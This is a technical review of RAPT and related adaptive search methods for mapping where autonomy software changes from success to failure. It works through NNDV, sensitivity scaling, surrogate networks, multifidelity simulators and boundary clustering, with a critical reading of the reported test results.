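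The slope at 0.30 comes from the model's default prediction. Mullins gave the Gaussian process a mean of zero and rescaled scores to lie between 0 and 1, so away from the data its predictions return towards 0, which here means failure. The model therefore predicts a drop beside any isolated success but not beside an isolated failure. Subtracting the average score first would fix this. If success scores 0.5 and failure −0.5, the midpoint still rates 4.2 but the scenario at 0.30 falls to 2.6. The effect should also fade as runs fill the gaps, so it matters mostly in the early rounds.

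Mullins used a kernel from the Matérn family, which allows for less smoothness than the kernel in this example. But a single kernel still covers the whole testing space, so fitting both cliffs and gentle slopes remains a problem. Mullins and colleagues recognised this in 2017, when RAPT had only the Gaussian-process search, and listed kernels that vary across the space as future work.

### Disagreement times distance

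Mullins's other formula does without a Gaussian process. *Nearest Neighbor Density and Variance* (NNDV) finds the *k* finished runs closest to a candidate and computes

*M*(*x*) = σ*K*(*x*)^*g* · *d**K*(*x*)^*v*

where σ*K* is the variance of those runs' scores and *d**K* is their average distance from the candidate. The exponents do the same job as before. A candidate rates highly if its neighbours had different outcomes and are far away.

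Variance makes no sense for labels such as "total success" and "safety success only", so for these Mullins replaced it with a measure called *unalikeability*:

*u* = Σ *c*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) / (*n*² − *n*), summed over all *i* ≠ *j*

The term *c* is 1 if two runs have different labels and 0 if they have the same one, and *n* is the number of runs compared. So *u* is the share of pairs with different labels. It is 0 if every run has the same label and 1 if no two runs share a label.

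Here are two candidates, each with four neighbours, and *g* = *v* = 1.

| Candidate | Outcomes of the four nearest runs | Pairs that disagree | Average distance | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | success, success, failure, failure | 4 of 6 (0.67) | 0.10 | 0.067 |
| Q | success, success, success, failure | 3 of 6 (0.50) | 0.20 | 0.100 |

The search runs Q because its neighbours are twice as far away as P's. P's neighbours differ more from each other, but they have already narrowed down the boundary's position. A tester who wanted sharper boundaries could raise *g*. If *v* stays at 1, the search chooses P once *g* passes about 2.4.

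The distance term also keeps the search from staying on one stretch of boundary. As runs accumulate there, neighbouring runs get closer together but their results still differ, so the rating falls in proportion to the distance. Eventually a more thinly sampled stretch has a higher rating.

NNDV handles cliffs better than a smooth model does because it never predicts anything beyond the outcomes already observed, so it can't overshoot beside a cliff. It also works with any number of modes. Where four modes meet at a corner, four neighbours may all have different labels, which gives *u* its maximum of 1.

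The rating is a crude measure. It uses the neighbours' outcomes and average distance but not their directions, so it doesn't show whether P lies between the successes and the failures or well off to one side of both. When the outcome is a numerical score, a long, even slope produces as much variance as a small cliff, so the search will use runs on the slope too. If all the neighbours agree, the rating is zero however far away they are. Distance counts equally along every axis unless the tester switches on *sensitivity scaling*, which shrinks the axes of parameters that seem to have little effect.

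### Choosing a batch

RAPT follows the usual loop, except that its first batch is random rather than space-filling. In each later round, it runs the highest-rated scenarios from a larger set of random candidates. Mullins illustrated the process on an artificial function with two parameters. After 50 runs, large areas had similar ratings. By 550 runs, the high ratings had shrunk to narrow bands along the predicted boundaries.

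Taking the top of the list risks the clustering that Gotovos and colleagues found in large batches. RAPT's published algorithm doesn't include their remedy of updating σ after each choice. The random candidates help somewhat, because the search can't be very greedy if it draws only twice as many candidates as it needs. NNDV could use the same remedy by counting scenarios already in the batch when it measures distance, since distances, like σ, don't depend on scores.

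### Tests on functions with known boundaries

Nobody knows where all the boundaries of real autonomy software are, so Mullins compared the methods on three artificial functions.

- *Custom2D* has two inputs and a continuous score, with 11 features that include peaks, valleys, plateaus and cliffs.
- *Plates2D* has two inputs and five possible labels. Each point takes the label of the nearest of several fixed "seed" points, so the space divides into flat plates with sharp, straight edges.
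- *Plates3D* does the same with three inputs.

The space-filling baseline was a Sobol sequence. The adaptive baseline was LOLA-Voronoi, an existing method that alternates between sampling where the score changes quickly and sampling where there are few runs. *Precision* is the share of runs that land near a true boundary, and *coverage* is the share of the true boundary that has a run near it. The runtimes include only the search methods, not the simulated missions.

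| Test | Sobol | LOLA-Voronoi | Gaussian process | NNDV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Custom2D, 1,000 runs** | | | | |
| Precision | 6.4% | 9.5% | 11.6% | 19.2% |
| Coverage | 31.8% | 49.0% | 48.4% | 59.2% |
| Runtime | 0.79 s | 27.2 s | 2.96 s | 0.65 s |
| Runs to convergence | 800 | 800 | 700 | 700 |
| **Plates2D, 1,000 runs** | | | | |
| Precision | 6.4% | 6.6% | 11.6% | 19.2% |
| Coverage | 31.7% | 39.4% | 48.4% | 59.2% |
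| Runtime | 0.79 s | 31.9 s | 2.96 s | 0.64 s |
| Runs to convergence | 1,100 | 960 | 600 | 500 |
| **Plates3D, 3,000 runs** | | | | |
| Precision | 3.5% | 4.2% | 7.4% | 12.2% |
| Coverage | 1.3% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| Runtime | 0.23 s | 246 s | 32.7 s | 2.1 s |
| Runs to convergence | 26,200 | not reached | 21,300 | 12,100 |

NNDV had the best precision and coverage on every function. After 3,000 runs on Plates3D, it had placed about 3.5 times as many runs near a boundary as the Sobol sequence.

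However, the two-input figures for Sobol, the Gaussian process and NNDV are suspect, because the precision, coverage and runtime on Custom2D are the same as on Plates2D, apart from rounding. Sobol's coverage should be similar on both functions, since an evenly spread design covers about the same share of any boundary. But its precision depends on the boundary's length, and an adaptive search would not give results within a tenth of a per cent of each other, in the same time, on two such different functions. Somebody probably copied one set of results into both places. It is safer to treat them as one result, for one of the two functions, until someone checks them against the journal version of the chapter, *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2018).

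The coverage figures, at least, make sense. In 2017, Mullins and colleagues counted a piece of boundary as covered if a run fell within a distance of 1 per cent of the axis length. A circle of that radius takes up 0.0314 per cent of a square, so 1,000 well-spread runs should cover about 31 per cent of any boundary, which is what the Sobol sequence achieved. The same calculation in three dimensions gives 1.3 per cent for 3,000 runs, which also matches the reported figure.

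The 2017 article defines convergence as the number of runs needed to cover 90 per cent of the boundaries. On Plates2D, NNDV converged after 500 runs but covered only 59 per cent after 1,000, so the convergence figures must use a looser distance than the coverage figures. Working backwards from the Sobol results suggests a distance of 2 to 3 per cent. At that distance, "converged" means that most of the boundary has a run within roughly 50 metres, on an axis two kilometres long.

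Convergence is probably the most useful measure for a tester with a limited budget, and NNDV has a solid but modest advantage on it. Sobol needed 2.2 times as many runs as NNDV to converge on both Plates2D and Plates3D. Going from two inputs to three multiplied the number of runs by about 24 for both methods, so the adaptive search did not slow that growth. On Custom2D, where performance changes gradually across some of the boundaries, NNDV saved only one run in eight.

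If precision also uses a distance of 1 per cent, the boundary behind the two-input figures is about 3.2 times as long as one side of the square. Someone who already knew where the boundary was could cover all of it with 160 runs, while NNDV covered 59 per cent of it with 1,000. No search can match perfect knowledge, but the gap suggests room for improvement.

The choice of competing methods also favours RAPT. Mullins points out that LOLA-Voronoi was designed to model the whole function accurately, not to find boundaries, and its precision rose and fell as it switched between exploring and refining. He didn't include straddle or any other rule designed to find boundaries. Straddle would need some adapting to work with five labels, but Custom2D has a numerical score, so a comparison there would have been informative. The Plates functions also suit NNDV particularly well, because their scores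 are constant within each plate and contain no noise, so any difference between neighbouring scores means there is an edge between them.

These tests are good evidence that NNDV beats an even spread of runs when there are two or three parameters and the boundaries are sharp, but only weak evidence that it beats other boundary searches.

### Computing cost

Fitting a Gaussian process to *n* runs takes time proportional to *n*³, while finding the nearest neighbours takes time proportional to *kn* log *n*. Going from 1,000 runs to 10,000 therefore makes a Gaussian-process fit 1,000 times slower, but a neighbour search only about 13 times slower.

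RAPT also rebuilds its model from scratch after every batch of *L* runs, so the cost of a whole search is higher.

| Method | One round | Whole search | Whole search, if *n* grows tenfold and *L* stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | *n*³ | *n*⁴/*L* | 10,000 times slower |
| NNDV | *kn* log *n* | *kn*² log *n* / *L* | about 130 times slower |

The difference in search time hardly matters at a few thousand runs. The Gaussian process took 33 seconds to search Plates3D, and NNDV took two. If each run were an hour-long mission, 1,000 machines would need three hours to simulate all 3,000, so the extra half-minute would be negligible. Even LOLA-Voronoi's four minutes would be tolerable. At that scale, NNDV is preferable because it places its runs better.

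Computing time and memory determine which methods are practical in larger studies. APL's biggest published search used a million runs, for which an ordinary Gaussian process would have to store a trillion correlations, or about 8 terabytes. Exact Voronoi cells, which divide the space according to the nearest run, need even more computation when there are many parameters. For *n* runs and *d* parameters, the computation includes a term of about *n*^(*d*/2), which is *n*⁹ with 18 parameters. NNDV's near-linear running time depends on finding neighbours quickly, and the usual lookup methods lose much of their speed as the number of parameters grows. But even comparing every run with every other takes time proportional to *n*², far less than the *n*³ of an ordinary Gaussian process.

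In 2017, Mullins and colleagues proposed reducing the computation Gaussian processes require by fitting many local ones instead of a single global one. Mullins later suggested updating the model with each batch rather than rebuilding it, which would help both methods.

### What the patent adds

Johns Hopkins University holds a US patent on RAPT, *Determining performance of autonomy decision-making engines* (Hawthorne, Mullins and Stankiewicz, 2022). The patent repeats much of Mullins's dissertation and contains no new experiments, but it adds some details.

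One question is how RAPT handles parameters that aren't numbers, such as the type of sonar. The search works in a space of continuous values, and the scenario generator translates each point into simulator settings, so each type could correspond to a section of an axis. If so, NNDV would treat two sonars next to each other on the axis as similar even if they have nothing in common.

The patent also sets out three criteria for judging a search. *Efficiency* means finding the boundaries in few runs. *Diversity* means sampling every type of boundary and the whole length of each one. *Scaling* means maintaining performance as the numbers of parameters and runs increase. Diversity is useful because a search could have perfect precision by placing every run on the same short stretch of boundary.

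Mullins's own tests don't support the description's claim that RAPT can describe a system's performance "exponentially faster" than earlier methods. In those tests, RAPT needed about half as many runs as a Sobol sequence on functions with sharp edges, and saved much less on Custom2D.

The main claims cover the whole process rather than any one formula. The process searches adaptively with a surrogate model, clusters the runs to determine the boundaries, and ranks scenarios by their distance from a boundary. One claim extends to a system that runs some of the chosen scenarios in the real world. Two narrower claims specify a Gaussian process. NNDV appears only in the description, but the main claims require only "a surrogate model", which may be broad enough to include it.

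## Does the search still work with many parameters or a slow simulator?

NNDV, the nearest-neighbour search that did best in APL's tests, needed 500 runs to converge on a function with two parameters and 12,100 on a similar function with three. Realistic missions have many more than three, and no computing cluster could keep up with growth at that rate. Mullins therefore made the search give less weight to parameters that hardly affect the outcome. He also tried to speed up each run by replacing the autonomy software with a neural network that imitates it. Other researchers save time by doing some of the runs in a cruder simulator.

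### Why distance becomes less useful

Suppose a tester wants a run within distance *r* of every scenario. With two parameters, each run covers a disc of area π*r*². With three, it covers a ball of volume 4π*r*³/3, so the tester needs about 0.75/*r* times as many runs. If *r* is 3 per cent of an axis's length, that is 25 times as many, close to the increase in Mullins's tests. Covering only the boundary takes fewer runs, because the boundary has one dimension fewer than the full space, but each new parameter still multiplies the number of runs by roughly 1/*r*.

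With 18 parameters, even 850,000 runs scattered evenly over the testing space would leave a typical scenario more than half an axis length from the nearest run. If that gap is shared equally among the axes, every parameter differs by at least an eighth of its range. Neighbouring runs this far apart can have different results almost anywhere, so NNDV's ratings become similar across the space and the search spreads its runs like a space-filling design.

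Gaussian-process searches have a similar problem. With many parameters, σ is large almost everywhere, so the straddle rule rates all candidates nearly the same. In tests from *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions*, straddle often did no better than random sampling. On two functions with 1,000 parameters, it identified almost none of the points it was supposed to find.

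### Stretching the axes that matter

Mullins's remedy is *sensitivity scaling*, and he calls the resulting search S-NDV. For each score, it fits a classification tree to the finished runs. A classification tree divides the runs into smaller and smaller groups, each time splitting on the parameter value that best separates the outcomes. Parameters whose splits separate the outcomes well get a high importance. The search multiplies each axis by its parameter's importance, computes the NNDV rating with the new distances, and averages the ratings over the *m* scores:

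*M*scaled(*x*) = (1/*m*) Σ *M*NNDV(*x* ∘ *VI*ᵢ)

Here *VI*ᵢ is the list of importances for score *i*, and ∘ means multiplying parameter by parameter.

The scaling changes which runs count as neighbours. In this example, a barrier's position has importance 1 and a small obstacle's position has importance 0.1.

| Finished run | Difference in barrier position | Difference in obstacle position | Plain distance | Scaled distance |
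|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| S | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Plain NNDV treats S as the nearer run. S-NDV picks R, whose barrier is almost in the same place. Fitting the trees takes little time, so the search still scales well to large numbers of runs.

To test scaling, Mullins added up to ten parameters that had no effect to his three-parameter function with flat plates, and gave each search 10,000 runs. When all ten are added, they make up about three quarters of the squared distance between two random scenarios. NNDV soon did no better than a Sobol sequence, and its precision fell by about 90 per cent, while S-NDV's fell by only about 15 per cent. The 90 per cent figure is a little surprising, since NNDV had only 3.5 times Sobol's precision in the earlier test, and losing that lead would mean a fall of about 70 per cent. The longer searches may explain the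 difference.

A second test had eight parameters and four scores, with each score depending on a different pair of parameters. The trees correctly identified which parameters affected which score. Mullins then searched on one, two, three or all four scores at once. Adding scores made no difference to Sobol, which does not use them, but made NNDV much worse. S-NDV also got worse but stayed ahead of Sobol.

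These results show that S-NDV can ignore parameters that have no effect, which is the easiest case for a tree. A parameter that matters only in a small part of the testing space is harder to handle, because its overall importance may be low. The search then shrinks its axis everywhere, including where it decides the outcome. A tree can also miss two parameters that matter only in combination, because it splits on one at a time. Mullins suggested that removing unimportant parameters altogether might work even better, but if the tree had underrated a parameter, removing it would make that mistake permanent.

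### The 18-parameter study

Mullins then tried S-NDV on the underwater mission that the Keyport engineers had helped design. The vehicle operates in an area three kilometres square. It must hold its position in three mission areas in a set order, surface in a transmission area during a time window, avoid obstacles and a no-go area, and return to a recovery point 30 metres across. The tidal current peaks at 3 metres per second, the vehicle's top speed, so the start time can have a large effect.

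| What varies | Parameters | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Start time | 1 | Midnight to noon |
| Opening and length of the transmission window | 2 | Opens 30–60 minutes after the start and lasts 30–60 minutes |
| Position of the transmission area | 2 | Western half |
| Position of the no-go area | 2 | South-eastern quarter |
| Positions of three small obstacles | 6 | Anywhere |
| Positions of two barriers, each 700 metres long | 4 | Within 400 metres of the centreline |
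| Order of the mission areas | 1 | All six orders |

Mullins again tested software with deliberately poor decision-making, so that all four performance modes would occur reasonably often. He submitted a million runs for each of two methods, a Sobol sequence and S-NDV, in batches of 10,000. He then removed invalid scenarios, such as those with an obstacle on top of the recovery point, which left 850,000 runs for Sobol and 883,000 for S-NDV.

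S-NDV spread its runs more evenly than Sobol did, sampling the most common mode (safety success only) less often and the two rare modes (total success and mission success only) more often. The share of boundary runs on the most common boundary, between safety success only and total failure, fell by 20 per cent, while the shares on the other five boundaries each grew by at least 50 per cent. If those changes are relative, the most common boundary must have had at least 71 per cent of Sobol's boundary runs and still had at least 57 per cent of S-NDV's.

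With S-NDV, runs were on average about 10 per cent closer to the boundary, and the boundary pairs were 4 to 8 per cent closer together. These gains matter because distances shrink very slowly as runs are added when there are 18 parameters. To bring evenly spread runs 4 per cent closer together, a tester would need about twice as many of them, and for 10 per cent, nearly seven times as many. This assumes that all 18 parameters count equally. If only six of them matter, the tester would need between 1.3 and 1.9 times as many runs.

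So S-NDV probably saved a lot of computing, but bringing the paired scenarios 8 per cent closer hardly made it clearer why their outcomes differ. Mullins calculated that even a distance of 0.01 could represent a 27-minute change in start time, or moving a small obstacle by 457 metres. He seems to have measured distance after the scaling, because without it 0.01 of a 12-hour range would be only about 7 minutes. If he calculated the importances separately for each method, part of the 10 per cent could come from measuring the two sets of runs on different scales.

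In one pair of scenarios, the vehicle fails both times to find a way round the barriers and heads for the transmission area. The transmission window is shorter in one scenario, so the vehicle leaves earlier and saves enough fuel to finish the mission. It then gets stuck between the barriers and the no-go area, and finally crosses the no-go area to get home. Mullins attributes the difference to the shorter window. The small obstacles also moved a lot between the two scenarios, but the vehicle didn't come near most of them. The explanation is convincing, but an engineer had to look at the tracks as well as the distance to reach it.

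The study is good evidence that the method can handle 18 parameters and a million runs, and that it improves somewhat on an even spread. It doesn't show how much of the boundary either method missed, because the true boundaries weren't known and Mullins couldn't measure precision or coverage. He also didn't run plain NNDV on the mission, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the scaling.

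### Searching in small regions

Trust regions are another way to deal with many parameters. The search in *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions* keeps several small boxes, called trust regions, and fits a separate Gaussian process in each. In every round, it moves each box to the point inside it where the predicted score is closest to the threshold. A box grows if the threshold lies well within its range of plausible scores, and otherwise shrinks. Once a box falls below half its starting volume, the search discards it and uses the straddle rule to place a new one. The boxes are longer along parameters that affect the score less, an idea similar to S-NDV's scaling.

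On eight problems with 10 to 1,000 parameters, this search usually did at least as well as its competitors. It took about 16 hours to choose its runs on a 200-parameter problem, compared with 19 minutes for straddle, but the extra time could be worthwhile if each simulation takes an hour. The search needs a numerical score and a threshold, and it assumes that the score varies fairly simply even with many parameters. Autonomy software with many sudden changes of plan may break that assumption. The classifier search of Betti and colleagues is a more natural choice for sudden changes, and its advantage over other classifier searches grew as they added parameters.

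### Imitating the autonomy software

Some autonomy software can't run faster than real time, so Mullins trained a neural network to make the same decisions, including the bad ones. The network's inputs are the remaining battery, the directions and distances to the waypoint and recovery point, and 360 sonar readings. Its output is the speed and heading the vehicle should take. It has two hidden layers, of 150 and 50 units.

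Training the network on recordings of the software doesn't work well. A small steering error puts the vehicle somewhere that isn't in the recordings, so the next error is larger. An existing method, DAgger, solves this by letting the network steer while the original software supplies the correct decision at each point. Most of those decisions are to keep going straight, so of the older examples, Mullins's version, Q-DAgger, keeps only those the network gets most wrong.

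He tested the methods on a mission with seven parameters: the positions of three obstacles and the starting battery level. Training used 250 scenarios.

| Training method | Correct performance mode | Average path error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 6% | 525 m | 6 h 12 min |
| DAgger | 85% | 70 m | 7 h 41 min |
| Q-DAgger, keeping the worst half | 84% | 61 m | 2 h 32 min |
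| Q-DAgger, keeping the worst quarter | 81% | 87 m | 2 h 12 min |

After the first round of training, all the networks matched at least 97.5 per cent of individual decisions, but one of them then predicted the mode correctly only 6 per cent of the time. A few decisions, such as when to turn back, determine the outcome of the whole mission.

The network made 100 decisions in 0.004 seconds, while APL's underwater software took 0.49 seconds, over 100 times as long. The comparison favours the network because APL's software was written in Matlab. The network speeds up only the decisions, so if they take half the simulation time, a run can become at most twice as fast.

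Mullins compared the network's boundaries with those of the original software on 5,000 evenly spread scenarios. About 87 per cent of the network's boundary regions matched real ones, and its estimates of the distance to a boundary were off by 0.0096 on average. About 95 per cent of the scenarios where the network predicted the wrong mode were near a boundary.

He proposed training the network on 50 to 100 runs of the real software, using 6,000 runs of the network to find boundaries, and checking the results with another 100 real runs. He didn't test the whole procedure. The final check should catch most of the false boundaries, but it can't reveal a real boundary that is missing from the network's map. At 84 per cent accuracy, the network would get about 800 of the 5,000 scenarios wrong. About 40 of those would be away from any boundary region, and they are the most worrying because the tester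 would have no particular reason to check them.

### Mixing crude and detailed simulators

A tester can also keep the autonomy software unchanged and simplify the simulated world around it. A crude simulator might give the vehicle the exact positions of obstacles instead of simulating its sensors. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (Chaudhuri and Willcox, 2026) reviews ways of combining crude and detailed models. In the adaptive version, the search chooses both the next scenario and which simulator to run it in. The crude simulator's scores can be wrong as long as they rise and fall with those of the detailed one. For example, if it always puts the vehicle 20 metres too close to obstacles, it still shows which scenarios bring the vehicle closest to them.

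*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to driving software. The method first runs a few hundred scenarios in both a crude and a detailed simulator, and trains a classifier to predict when the two will agree on whether the car fails. An evolutionary search then generates new scenarios. If the classifier predicts agreement with high confidence, the scenario runs in the crude simulator, and otherwise in the detailed one. The table gives the average number of failures per search that the detailed simulator confirmed, with the same time limit for each method.

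| Scenario | Detailed simulator only | Detailed simulator and surrogate model | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Another car cutting in | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Motorway lane change | 16 | 37 | 44 |

Overall, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31 per cent fewer detailed runs. Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier, but it seems to have played a minor part. In their control experiment, it increased the number of failures by only 17 per cent for one driving system and 22 per cent for the other, compared with choosing a simulator at random. Most of the gain must have come from something else about mixing the simulators. Extra runs alone don't explain it, since SimFusion did only 14 per cent more runs than the detailed search in the braking scenario and slightly fewer in the cut-in scenario.

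Missed failures are a bigger concern for boundary mapping. When Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the crude simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20 per cent of the braking scenarios and 16 per cent of the lane changes failed. Such misses matter less in a search for failures, which still finds plenty of others, but on a boundary map they would move edges or hide whole failure regions.

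Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, correct the cheap results instead of accepting or rejecting them. Near each candidate scenario, they combine *n* predictions from a surrogate model of the expensive system with results from the cheap one, including *k* extra cheap runs. The weight on the cheap results is

β = *k*/(*k* + *n*) · Cov(*Y*ᵣ, *Y*ₛ)/Var(*Y*ₛ)

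where *Y*ᵣ stands for the predicted scores of the expensive system and *Y*ₛ for the cheap scores. If the two are unrelated, β is zero and the cheap runs have no influence.

Using results from a lower-fidelity system worked well when it was reasonably similar to the system being tested. On a task that paired real driving images with synthetic copies, the correlation was about 0.5, and using the lower-fidelity results raised the share of tests that found a failure from 14 to 24 per cent. On a motion-planning task, the correlation in the failure regions was only about 0.15, and using them helped little. Parashar and colleagues also tested a real four-legged robot, with a simulation as the lower-fidelity system. In 30 tests, about 60 per cent of their scenarios caused failures, against 50 per cent for an earlier method that combined the two systems with a Gaussian process. They repeated the experiment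 only twice, so the difference could be due to chance.

Both of these methods look for failures, and the savings would probably be smaller for boundary mapping. Sorokin and colleagues found that their simulators mostly agreed on safe scenarios and disagreed on dangerous ones. A small error in the physics is most likely to change the outcome close to a boundary, where an adaptive search does most of its runs. The crude simulator would therefore be most useful early on, for ruling out large areas where the outcome is clear. Even there, a tester would need to repeat some of its runs in the detailed simulator.

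## How are boundary scenarios sorted into distinct modes?

A large search can produce a million runs. To sort them, RAPT first assigns each run to a performance mode, then splits each mode into connected regions of the testing space, pairs neighbouring runs across each boundary, and keeps the closest pairs.

If the scores are yes-or-no labels, the first step is trivial, because each combination of labels is a mode. If a score is a measurement, such as a distance, RAPT needs a way to group similar values. Mullins wanted algorithms that work without being given the number of modes or the shape of their regions. That ruled out k-means, a common clustering method that needs the number of clusters and works best when they are round. He chose *mean-shift* clustering to group the scores and *DBSCAN* to group the scenarios.

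### The procedure on six runs

Suppose a tester varies one obstacle's position and measures how close the vehicle gets to its waypoint.

| Run | Obstacle position | Closest distance to waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 4 m |
| B | 0.20 | 10 m |
| C | 0.24 | 300 m |
| D | 0.34 | 306 m |
| E | 0.46 | 7 m |
| F | 0.56 | 15 m |

Mean-shift repeatedly moves each score to the average of the scores near it. The tester sets a width, here 10 metres. Run A starts at 4, and the scores within 10 metres of it (4, 7 and 10) average 7. The scores within 10 metres of 7 also include 15, so the next average is 9. The next round gives 9 again, so the algorithm stops. Runs B, E and F also end at 9, while C and D end at 303. The six runs therefore form two modes, one in which the vehicle gets close to the waypoint and one in which it stays far away.

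The width determines the number of modes. Each of the six runs is its own mode at 2 metres, while at 400 metres they all belong to one mode and there is no boundary to find.

RAPT then applies DBSCAN to the scenarios in each mode separately. The tester sets a radius and a minimum number of runs. A run is a *core* run if at least that many runs, counting itself, lie within the radius. Core runs within one radius of each other belong to the same region, so a chain of them can form a region of any shape. A run that isn't core joins a region if it is within the radius of one of that region's core runs. The algorithm treats any other run as noise.

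With a minimum of two runs, DBSCAN gives these results for A, B, E and F, the runs that got close to the waypoint.

| Radius | Regions |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | None; all four runs are noise |
| 0.15 | Two: A and B, E and F |
| 0.30 | One: A, B, E and F |

At a radius of 0.30, B and E are close enough to join, even though C and D lie between them and missed the waypoint by 300 metres. C and D can't affect how DBSCAN groups B and E, because they belong to another mode.

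RAPT now finds the nearest run across each boundary. B and C are 0.04 apart and are each other's nearest neighbour in the opposite mode. D and E are 0.12 apart and form another pair. A cutoff of 0.15 keeps both pairs, while 0.10 keeps only B and C.

Merging the two regions doesn't change the pairs, but it puts both on a single boundary. A tester who then ran only the closest pair from each boundary would choose B and C and never test the edge between D and E.

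### Choosing the settings

For the 18-parameter underwater mission, Mullins set the radius to 0.2 and the minimum to 20 runs. On the original axes, runs in 18 dimensions are so far apart that this radius would have left nearly all of them classified as noise. RAPT avoids this by applying sensitivity scaling before clustering, so any mistake in the importances also affects the regions.

The 20-run minimum keeps stray runs from becoming regions, but it can also remove a small pocket of failures. If the search put only 15 runs in the pocket, standard DBSCAN would label them all as noise and RAPT would report no boundary there.

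The cutoff for pairs can be a fixed distance or a percentile. Mullins describes keeping the closest 20 per cent of the pairs on each boundary, since nobody knows beforehand what distance is reasonable in a space with many parameters. For the underwater mission he gives the 80th percentile, which may be the same rule counted from the other end. A percentile cutoff always keeps some pairs, however far apart they are, so an engineer also has to check the distance before concluding that the change in performance is sharp.

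### Tests on known boundaries

In 2017, Mullins and colleagues compared this procedure with a simpler one. The simpler method estimates how steeply the score changes at each run, keeps the steepest 10 per cent of runs, and groups them into boundaries using DBSCAN. It finds where performance changes but doesn't identify the modes on either side.

The researchers used the same three artificial functions as in the search tests, but spread the runs evenly so that a poor search couldn't spoil the comparison. Precision is the share of the runs a method selected that were near a boundary. Recall is the share of all near-boundary runs that the method selected.

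| Function | Runs | Gradient filter: precision | Gradient filter: recall | Mean-shift: precision | Mean-shift: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom2D | 5,000 | 75.6% | 57.6% | 50.2% | 86.1% |
| Plates2D | 5,000 | 96.6% | 33.4% | 100% | 87.7% |
| Plates3D | 15,000 | 83.8% | 89.2% | 100% | 60.5% |

Mean-shift's perfect precision on the Plates functions is expected, because their labels change only at an edge. On Custom2D, where the score is continuous, about half the runs it selected were not near a true boundary, probably because mean-shift has to divide a gentle slope somewhere and the pairing step then reports a boundary there.

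Mullins and colleagues concluded that mean-shift has better precision and recall when scores are discrete. The table supports this for precision, but the gradient filter had much higher recall on Plates3D.

The filter keeps a fixed 10 per cent of runs, which explains much of the variation in its recall. The precision and recall on Plates2D imply that about 1,450 of the 5,000 runs were near a boundary. The filter kept only 500 runs, so it could find at most 35 per cent of the boundary runs, and it found 33 per cent. On Plates3D, about 1,400 of the 15,000 runs were near a boundary and the filter kept 1,500, so the percentage happened to be about right, but nobody would know the right percentage on a real mission.

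The tests support using mean-shift with labelled outcomes, which is how RAPT's main studies scored their missions. The results are much less encouraging for continuous scores. The tests also used thousands of runs and at most three parameters, so they provide little evidence about sparse data in 18 dimensions.

### Splitting success and failure into finer outcomes

Scores for mission success and safety success may not reflect changes in a vehicle's behaviour. Suppose a mission succeeds only if the vehicle both surveys an area and transmits its data. As an obstacle moves, the vehicle might go from surveying without transmitting to transmitting without surveying. The mission fails either way, so the mission success score shows no boundary. The change appears only in the more detailed scores, as a *sub-boundary*.

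The original procedure was slow when applied to every score in RAPT's score tree at once, so APL developed *sub-clustering*, which works down the tree.

1. It groups the runs by the scores at the top, such as mission success and safety success.
2. It splits each group using the scores one level down, and pairs neighbouring runs across the new divisions.
3. It repeats this within each smaller group until it reaches the bottom of the tree or can't split the group any further.

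To find the boundary for one score, such as a collision with one obstacle, RAPT merges all the small groups that share a value for that score. This takes little extra time because RAPT has already done the splitting and pairing.

The underwater mission's tree had four levels, with 66 detailed scores at the bottom. Mullins found 153 distinct types of sub-cluster in about 853,000 runs, whereas the top two scores gave only four modes. In 2019, Mullins and colleagues reported that sub-clustering took about 20 seconds, compared with about two hours for the original procedure on all 66 scores. They wrote that the timing test used 863,000 runs, but the chart of the results shows 30,000. If 30,000 is right and the time grows with the square of the number of runs, as they say it does, sub-clustering the full set would take between four and five hours. The original procedure would take more than two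 months, so the analysis would still be practical only with sub-clustering.

A search can detect a sub-boundary without locating it precisely. Mullins notes that a search guided by the top scores concentrates its runs on the top-level boundaries and samples the regions between them thinly, so the two scenarios in a sub-boundary pair tend to be far apart. Searching on all the detailed scores worked for an artificial function with two parameters, but with many parameters it spreads the runs too thinly. He recommends treating a wide pair as a sign that a sub-boundary exists, then running another search on only the relevant scores.

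The 153 types of outcome do not represent 153 different behaviours. When Mullins later chose sub-boundaries for live tests, he found that most of the ones he left out were permutations of the same behaviours, such as visiting the mission areas in a different order. Others came from software faults that appeared only by chance.

### Using a pair to diagnose a decision

An engineer can diagnose a decision by comparing the two scenarios from the previous section that have different transmission windows. In scenario 250888, the underwater vehicle stays safe but fails its mission. The shorter window in scenario 565496 makes the vehicle leave the barriers earlier, and it completes the mission but breaks a safety rule.

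Mullins identified the transmission window as the cause by elimination. RAPT's viewer draws each scenario as a line across 18 parallel axes, one per parameter, and shows how sensitive the scores are to each. The start time and the order of the mission areas strongly affect performance but were the same in both scenarios, so they couldn't explain the difference. The small obstacles and the no-go area had moved a lot, but in 250888 the vehicle barely interacted with them. That left the window's opening time and length, which differed slightly and to which the scores were highly sensitive.

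The shorter window explains well why one mission succeeded. It explains the safety result less completely, because the vehicle in 565496 broke the rules by crossing the no-go area, which was in a different place. An engineer could test the explanation by rerunning 250888 three times, changing only the window length, then only the opening time, and then only the location of the no-go area. The single-parameter explanation is confirmed if the shorter window alone lets the vehicle finish its mission, and wrong if only some combination of changes does.

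The pair also shows that different clusters of outcomes can share a cause. The vehicle steers by a *potential field*, in which goals attract it and obstacles repel it, and it can get stuck where the two cancel out. Mullins traces both this pair and another, which lies between total success and total failure, to that weakness, so a developer who treated each boundary as a separate bug would count the same flaw twice. In the second pair, the vehicle follows the same path in both scenarios until it reaches a barrier, which it gets around in only one of them.

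Sorting can also mistakenly put different kinds of failure in the same mode. A vehicle can miss a waypoint because it misjudges its fuel or because it gets stuck behind a barrier, and both runs may receive the same scores.

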